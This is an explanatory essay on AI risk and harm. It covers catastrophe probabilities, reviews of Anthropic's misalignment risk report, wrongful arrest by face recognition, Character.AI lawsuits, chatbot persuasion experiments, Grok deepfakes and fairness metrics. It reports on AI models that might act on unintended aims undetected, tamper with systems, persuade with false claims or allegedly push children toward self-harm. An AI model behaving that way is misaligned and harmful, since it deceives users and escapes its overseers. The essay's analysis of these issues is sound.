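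In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This criterion readily justifies the risks of driving, since most people both impose them and benefit from the roads. The fraud model is harder to justify this way, because the families bear the risk of having their payments wrongly stopped while the savings mostly go to others. The agency would have a better case if the model also got payments to those families faster.

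The word "system" is the weak point in Hansson's proposal, because a developer could say that AI as a whole benefits everyone and use that to justify any particular risky product. To be useful, the test has to apply to something narrower, such as a single model and the people it is used on.

The objection is stronger against the claim that risk harms people than against the claim that it wrongs them. Reckless testing, like the employer's secret reading of staff messages, may wrong people without leaving them worse off. The distinction matters in practice because a court that only compensates losses cannot award the pedestrian anything, while a regulator can take the car off the road before anyone is hurt.

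### Rare catastrophes and expected value

The hardest disputes about priorities concern disasters that may never happen. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial for neglecting a basic principle of risk assessment: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it.

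Expected value makes the principle precise. Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Its expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year (8 billion ÷ 1 million). By this measure, it is eight times as bad as a faulty medical device that is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, even though the technology will almost certainly kill nobody in any given year. The gap is far larger if we also count the future generations who would never be born.

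The result is very sensitive to the probability.

| Yearly chance of killing 8 billion people | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

Nobody can reliably tell which of these rows applies to an event that has never happened. Depending on the row, the catastrophe is either a much bigger problem than the medical device or almost no problem at all. Multiplying a guess by 8 billion gives a number that is just as uncertain as the guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

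Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), point out another difficulty. Any very small probability comes from an argument, and the argument could be wrong. The full probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a thousand times the original estimate. Distrust of tiny probabilities is therefore not always a reason to ignore a risk, since the true probability may be higher than the estimate.

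A further objection is that even if the numbers are right, maximizing expected value is the wrong decision rule. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However small a probability you give the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Some philosophers conclude that we should ignore probabilities below some threshold, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold and what period it should cover. A one-in-a-million yearly risk is roughly a one-in-ten-thousand risk over a century, so the same risk could fall below or above the threshold depending on the period used.

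Even someone who accepts expected value has to ask what a given effort would achieve. A programme that reduces the one-in-a-million risk by 1% prevents 80 expected deaths a year, while fixing the medical device prevents 1,000. The size of a catastrophe is a reason to look for ways to make it less likely, but it doesn't by itself show that the next million euros should be spent on preventing it.

### What the estimates rest on

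Many people who worry about AI catastrophe do not think the probability is tiny, so objections to relying on tiny probabilities don't apply to their view. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They surveyed the experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

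Experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They rated two risks as the most severe on average: dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and competition between developers or states, with a 16.6% chance. The other three in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

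The experts also considered a scenario with practical mitigations. They still put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

These figures are much higher than one in a million, but Saeri and colleagues say that they summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that the different thresholds for catastrophe may not be equivalent, and the gap is large. American government agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the $100 billion threshold corresponds to at most 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million in the other threshold. Experts could therefore have answered "catastrophic" with either a stock market crash or a pandemic in mind.

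Readers also can't simply combine the 24 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so the same imagined disaster may appear more than once. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, even with mitigations in place. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

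Who decides how much risk is tolerable also matters. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a form of moral hazard, because those able to reduce a risk are not the ones who would suffer most from it.

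A developer needs more than a poll to support a claim that its own system's risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests broadly on three claims: the models probably can't do much serious damage unnoticed, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if such misalignment existed.

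*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk is low. The review was written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

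A safety claim that rests on a model's limited capability needs to be checked again for each stronger model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

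All of this is consistent with the Delphi results, because Anthropic and METR assessed one company's models at one point in time, while the experts considered everything that anyone might build or do with AI over five years.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

Present and future risks overlap in the experts' top five. False information is already a problem, and a catastrophe could also develop slowly as damage to society accumulates. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it must come from rogue AI. Another thought the most pressing current risk was corporations using AI unethically.

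Researchers tend to focus either on preventing harm or on mitigating new risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. Ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly dealt with risks from capabilities AI systems might develop. Both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

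Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score how far each AI ethics or AI safety paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, while safety papers were more likely to acknowledge the other field or try to connect the two.

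The 95.4% figure shows that the fields rarely discuss each other, but it isn't evidence that most researchers are hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, yet their scale gives the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on error rates in mortgage decisions might not mention the other field because extinction is irrelevant to its topic. The small number of attacks also suggests that most researchers aren't hostile.

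Some critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Each step needs evidence. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and more investment does not necessarily reduce attention to present harms.

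Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

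Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, they thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The one result in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where the extinction stories lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such effect in the third and largest experiment.

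This is fairly good evidence against a simple distraction effect on readers, at least in the short term. But participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the negative impacts of AI described in 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The most common category was socioeconomic and environmental risk. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also emphasized this category, while right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use. Doomsday stories therefore don't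 seem to have displaced coverage of other risks, although the sample excluded articles behind paywalls.

Neither study tracked where money or staff went. A direct test would measure what institutions do, for instance whether a regulator inspects fewer recruitment tools after setting up a team on catastrophic risk.

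## Harm to individuals

AI can harm an identifiable person in at least four ways. A system can make a wrong decision about them, and they may lose their liberty or livelihood as a result. It can influence them in conversation and so affect their health or their autonomy, the ability to live by their own judgement. Someone can use it against them, for instance by faking an intimate picture of them, which damages their dignity and reputation. And an organisation can use it to work out things they never disclosed, which invades their privacy.

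### A wrong decision: the arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The accusation rested on two blurry surveillance photos, according to Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, and Williams spent 30 hours in an overcrowded detention facility, where he had to sleep on a cement floor. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that face recognition software had wrongly picked out his driving licence photo. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

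Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the faces with the most similar numbers. It can return a lookalike even if the right person isn't in the database, and a bigger database contains more lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million licence photos would produce about ten false matches. Even if the software also finds the right person, any one match has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being correct.

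A facial recognition match is a reasonable place to start an investigation but a poor reason to arrest anyone. Showing the person's photo to a witness doesn't solve the problem, because the software chose someone who looks like the culprit and the witness may choose them for the same reason.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on Williams's behalf in 2021, alleging that the police had violated his constitutional rights. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) states that the agreement aims to end warrants based on an unsupported face match. According to the ACLU of Michigan, police may not hold a lineup based on a match without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. They must also train officers in the risks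 of facial recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Nobody seriously disputes the false match, the arrest or the detention. The case was settled without a verdict on whether the police broke the law. In a statement quoted in Fox 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the department said that officers had been following general policies at the time. It has since written a policy specific to face recognition, which requires three independent sign-offs and allows a match to be used only as a tip.

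The police would very probably not have arrested Williams if they had looked for other evidence, since he had nothing to do with the theft. More accurate software might have helped too, but it would still sometimes return a lookalike, so requiring other evidence is the more dependable safeguard. This also applies to decisions about people's livelihoods. An agency makes the same mistake as the Detroit police if it stops a benefit because of a model's score without checking the claimant's records.

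### Influence in conversation: the Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI's users chat with AI characters that play friends, therapists or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had suffered a mental breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Private lawsuits allege that the company's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, The News International, 2026). The company settled several such lawsuits in 2026. US states and foreign regulators have also investigated it.

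Setzer's death and his attachment to the chatbot are documented. The claim that a chatbot caused any of the deaths remains an allegation, because settlements end cases before a trial can test it. Even a trial would have struggled to prove it, since suicide rarely has a single cause and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. On the counterfactual account of harm, we would have to know whether the teenager would have lived without the chatbot, and perhaps nobody can know that. It is easier to argue that the product was dangerous, because a service that plays a romantic partner to a 14-year-old exposes the child to a serious risk, whether or not it contributed to a particular death.

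This uncertainty also makes it hard to say what would have prevented the deaths. The obvious measures are reliable age checks, a ban on romantic role-play with minors, and software that detects talk of suicide and alerts someone who can help. Keeping children away from the chatbots might have saved lives if the chatbots were a major cause, but it would have done less if they were mostly a refuge for children in trouble. In that case, alerting an adult could still have helped.

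Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In the United States, a company's bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against it and leaves people with unpaid claims competing with other creditors. In December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

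### Persuasion and manipulation

Influencing someone's decisions doesn't necessarily harm their autonomy. Persuasion changes a person's mind by giving them reasons or evidence that they can assess for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their judgement or exploits a weakness in it, for example by deceiving them or playing on their loneliness. A doctor who tells a patient what smoking does to the lungs is persuading them. A companion app that tells users it will be heartbroken if they log off is manipulating them, because the guilt this causes has no bearing on whether they should log off.

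Manipulation often depends on secrecy, since many tactics stop working once people notice them, but a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in. False information is harder to classify because it looks like a reason, so the listener believes they are judging evidence. Giving someone false information is manipulation if the speaker is lying, but not if they have made an honest mistake. A chatbot may not intend anything, in which case it makes more sense to ask whether its developer rewarded it for changing people's minds without checking whether its claims were true.

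*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The discussions lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

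The average version of the chatbot moved opinion 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These figures are average shifts along a scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

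In these experiments, tailoring arguments to people's personal data, a common worry about AI manipulation, added only 0.43 points on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made more difference, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. This looks more like persuasion than manipulation, but many of the model's factual claims were wrong.

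Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 claims, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when the instructions emphasised information and 78% when they didn't. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasiveness, because when the researchers told another model to make up facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to require accuracy without making a model much less persuasive, although the most persuasive models in the study did not achieve both.

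In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions across two experiments. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Emphasising information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, but they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

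The newest experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (including four world champions) and professional canvassers. These recruits argued by text with strangers, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

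| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI still outperformed the debaters after they were coached against it, but it did no better than they did once it had to write at human length and speed. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

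Most of the AI's effect on participants' opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. Participants could also barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, which is more troubling for autonomy because people can't assess evidence for themselves if they can't tell which of it is true. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

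All of these participants were adults paid to have short conversations with a stranger. The experiments are good evidence about a single political chat, but little evidence about a teenager who confides in the same character for months.

### Misuse by another person: the Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, some users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real adults and children into sexualised images without their consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that this took only a picture and a few words.

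The scale is uncertain. An AI Forensics study of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year, described by Computer Weekly, found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people presenting as women. The study gives some idea of what users wanted from Grok, but doesn't establish how many of the people pictured were real or had consented. Vergnolle also cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but it comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, rather than a regulator or court.

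A fake sexual picture of someone harms their reputation if people believe it or treat the person differently because of it. It also harms their dignity, even if nobody is fooled, because it makes a sexual object of someone who never agreed to it. Labelling such images as AI-generated may therefore protect a victim's reputation, but it does little to protect their dignity.

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation followed a statement by the Internet Watch Foundation that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

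The investigation into X was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not found a breach. If it finds one, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom has also warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. A victim's protection may therefore depend on whether somebody made the deepfake on a social network or in a separate app.

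The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating but has not reached a decision.

An EU ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). One day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’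 but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too soon to judge a ban, but the result supports Vergnolle's doubt that new rules will help much without vigorous enforcement.

Grok almost certainly produced sexualised images of real people, but it remains unproven that X broke the law. Vergnolle also mentions accusations that Grok's developer trained it on child sexual abuse material and left out standard safeguards, but nobody has yet proved these claims in court.

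Many of the images would not have been made if Grok had refused to undress real people from the start. X announced its measures within days of the investigation opening, which suggests that at least some safeguards were not technically difficult. Determined abusers could still have used a nudification website, but they would have had to look for one, whereas Grok was already part of a social network where they could share the results.

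### Inferences about people without their knowledge

People usually protect their privacy by choosing what to reveal. Machine learning makes this less effective, because a model can use what some people reveal to infer what others have kept to themselves. Suppose a supermarket asks its customers whether they are pregnant, and a few thousand answer. It trains a model to find shopping patterns common among the pregnant customers, then runs the model on all its customers. A woman who declined to answer starts receiving advertisements for prams, and her family sees them.

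She has grounds for complaint whether or not the model is right. If she is pregnant, the supermarket has taken away her choice about when to tell her family. If she isn't, it has spread a false belief about her, which could harm her if an employer saw it. A more accurate model would make fewer false inferences but subject more people to true ones. If the supermarket never uses the inference, she may have been wronged but arguably left no worse off, like the employees whose employer secretly read their messages.

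Conversations with chatbots are especially revealing. A user may never mention a diagnosis, but someone could infer one from months of messages about sleep, work and relationships. This is one reason the sale of Character.AI caused alarm. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block it over children's privacy. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

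Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that adults' information will move with the platform to its new owner so that they can keep using their accounts, but that under-18s' accounts and data will not. This protects children only if the company knows which users are under 18. A 15-year-old who gave a false age when signing up may be treated as an adult, and the company might have to analyse the child's private conversations to discover their real age.

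### Harms without a complaint

Williams knew about his arrest and could show that it was a mistake, and the ACLU sued on his behalf. Even so, he waited more than four years for a settlement. Many people harmed by AI are in a much weaker position. Someone may never see the fake picture of them that colleagues are passing around, or learn that an employer rejected them because a model inferred that they were ill.

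Others know what happened but can't prove that AI caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues detected persuasion by comparing large groups of people who had different conversations. No single participant could show that the chatbot had changed their mind, because they might have changed it anyway after thinking about the issue for ten minutes. Parents who believe that a chatbot contributed to their child's death have a similar difficulty proving it.

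Even a victim with good evidence may be unable to complain effectively. They may be a child, or too ashamed to come forward. The person who made the picture may be anonymous, and the company that ran the chatbot may be bankrupt.

Regulators and courts can reduce this dependence on complaints by requiring organisations to look for harm themselves. Detroit's audit, for example, may uncover wrongful arrests of people who never learned that face recognition had led the police to them. But it covers only cases in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant, so it would miss people whom officers questioned because of a false match and then released.

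## Harm to groups

Harm to a group usually shows only when somebody compares many people's outcomes. For example, this is how somebody might discover that a mortgage model refuses applicants from one neighbourhood too often. The people harmed may not know that they form a group.

### Shared identity, legal protection and sorting by data

An ethnic group, a religious community or the speakers of a language share an identity. Members generally know they belong, and they can organise if someone treats them badly.

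The law protects a somewhat different set of groups. American federal law, for instance, bars employers from discriminating by race, sex or disability, or against workers aged 40 or over. Few people over 40 think of themselves as a community. Poor people more often do, but federal employment law doesn't protect them as such.

Other groups exist only because a system has sorted people's data. A lender using a model might find that customers who fill in forms at three in the morning on an old phone tend to miss payments, and might charge all of them more. These customers have never met, have no name for what they have in common and don't know that anyone has grouped them.

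Brent Mittelstadt argues in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017) that people sorted in this way have a collective interest in what others learn about the group and how they use it. Privacy law mostly gives individuals control over information that identifies them. But an insurer might learn from 10,000 volunteers that a certain typing rhythm is an early sign of illness, then raise premiums for everyone who types that way. The volunteers, like the customers who told the supermarket they were pregnant, could consent only for themselves. Mittelstadt calls this collective interest "group privacy" and wants it weighed alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

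Discrimination law has often protected traits that people can't change or shouldn't have to. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter argues that membership of a group that a model sorts people into, even one based on typing rhythm, can work like an inborn trait in practice, because people can't change their behaviour to escape a category they don't know about. It is difficult to decide how far to extend this argument, since every useful model sorts people, and a lender has to treat people with unpaid debts differently from people without them. The argument is most persuasive for groupings that people can't discover and that have no evident connection with the decision.

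When a system sorts people into groups, a group can also match a protected one, even if it is labelled differently. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* points out that developers can tell a system to ignore ethnicity, but other data may act as a proxy for it, and such proxies are hard to predict or detect.

### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two ways of harming a group. Allocative harm means withholding a good, such as a loan, a job or a hospital bed. Representational harm means demeaning or erasing a group. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which denied nobody a job or a loan but was plainly degrading. A speech recogniser that can't process a regional accent erases people who have that accent in a milder way. The sexualised Grok images, most of which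 seem to have shown women, demeaned women in general as well as the individuals pictured.

A regulator that examines only decisions will miss representational harm that occurs without one. Such harm is often connected to decisions, though. If a model regularly describes women as kind and men as capable, an employer who reads its descriptions may promote more men.

### Whether a group can be harmed over and above its members

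Harm to a group could simply mean harm to many of its members, but some philosophers think it can be more than that. A language community illustrates their argument. Suppose translation tools, voice assistants and AI tutors work well only in a country's majority language. Speakers of a minority language find that school and work go better in the majority one. They switch one by one, and within two generations hardly anyone speaks the minority language.

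1. Some goods belong to a community rather than to any one person. Nobody can have a living language alone.
2. The community has an interest of its own in keeping such a good.
3. An event that sets back an interest harms whoever has that interest.
4. The tools set back the community's interest, even though each person who switched gained by doing so.
5. So the tools harmed the community, and this harm is not just the sum of harms to its members.

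An individualist will reject the second step because only people, not communities, want and feel things. Each speaker gained by switching languages once others were doing so, but many might have been better off still if the tools had worked in both languages. On the counterfactual account, this is an ordinary harm to many individuals. Adding a separate harm to the community counts the same loss twice. It is also risky, because community leaders could invoke the group's interests against members who want to leave.

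One reply draws on Joseph Raz's account of collective rights in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz accepts that the interests belong to individuals, but points out that one person's interest in a shared good may be too weak to put anyone else under a duty. One speaker's wish for a voice assistant in their own language hardly obliges a company to build one, but the combined interest of 50,000 speakers might. Compensating individuals also has limits, since paying each speaker would not bring back a lost language.

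Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that a community has a welfare of its own, and with it the conclusion as stated in step 5. A regulator can still use the point that some losses can't be divided into individual complaints or repaired one person at a time. The argument is less useful for sorted groups such as late-night borrowers. They share no way of life that a lender could destroy, so harm to them looks like harm to many individuals with the same complaint. Mittelstadt's idea of a collective interest is easier to defend if it means the members' combined interests than if it means an interest of the group itself.

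### Why measures of fairness conflict

People who agree that a system should treat two groups equally may still disagree about which numbers should be equal. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims that contain errors. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, of which 500 in group A and 200 in group B contain an error, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In each group, the model catches 80% of the faulty claims, and 80% of its flags are right.

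In group A, the model catches 400 of the 500 faulty claims. If those are 80% of its flags, it flags 500 claims in all, 100 of them wrongly. In group B, it catches 160 of the 200 faulty claims and flags 200 in all, 40 of them wrongly. Group A has 500 correct claims and group B has 800. The false positive rate, which is the share of correct claims that the model flags, is 100 ÷ 500 = 20% in group A and 40 ÷ 800 = 5% in group B. A claimant in group A who made no mistake is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

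The agency can make the false positive rates equal, but then something else has to differ.

| What the agency makes equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of faulty claims caught; 80% of flags right | Correct claims flagged | 20% | 5% |
| 80% of faulty claims caught; 20% of correct claims flagged | Flags that are right | 80% | 50% |
| 80% of flags right; 5% of correct claims flagged | Faulty claims caught | 20% | 80% |

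Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), derived the general relation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c,

where p is the base rate, v the share of flags that are right and c the share of true cases caught. If v and c are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for graded risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

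Both results followed a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were broadly right. The recorded reoffending rates differed, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so an imperfect tool could not have satisfied both sides.

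In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden doubts that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and a program that predicts heads or tails from that bias alone. If the people are divided between two rooms, the error rates may differ because the coins in one room are more heavily biased, even though nobody has been treated unfairly. The argument is convincing for coins, but a coin's bias is a physical fact, whereas a defendant's record depends partly on where the police patrol. If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates are distorted, and a high score can be equally "reliable" for both groups without being fair.

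The theorems don't show which measure of fairness is right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that technical fixes for bias need a mathematical notion of fairness, which is hard to find. It is reasonable to choose a measure based on what happens to people who are flagged. Wrongly flagged people have the most at stake if a flag leads to jail or a stopped payment, but the people the model misses lose more if a flag leads to free help with the form. An agency can also try to narrow the gap in base rates. If group A makes more mistakes because the form is available only in a language many of its members read poorly, translating it would help more than any adjustment to the model.

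### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to rate applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Civil servants examined the high-scoring applications but could not see why the model had scored them highly. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" was one of the model's categories, and that Amnesty's researchers concluded this gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores.

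Officials also kept data on second nationalities that they should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the records still covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018.

The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against victims. Fair checks would have been only a nuisance. If officials had chosen families at random and treated them just as harshly, they might have ruined as many people. The model's main effect was probably to determine which families suffered, so fixing it alone would have spread the harm more evenly without necessarily reducing it.

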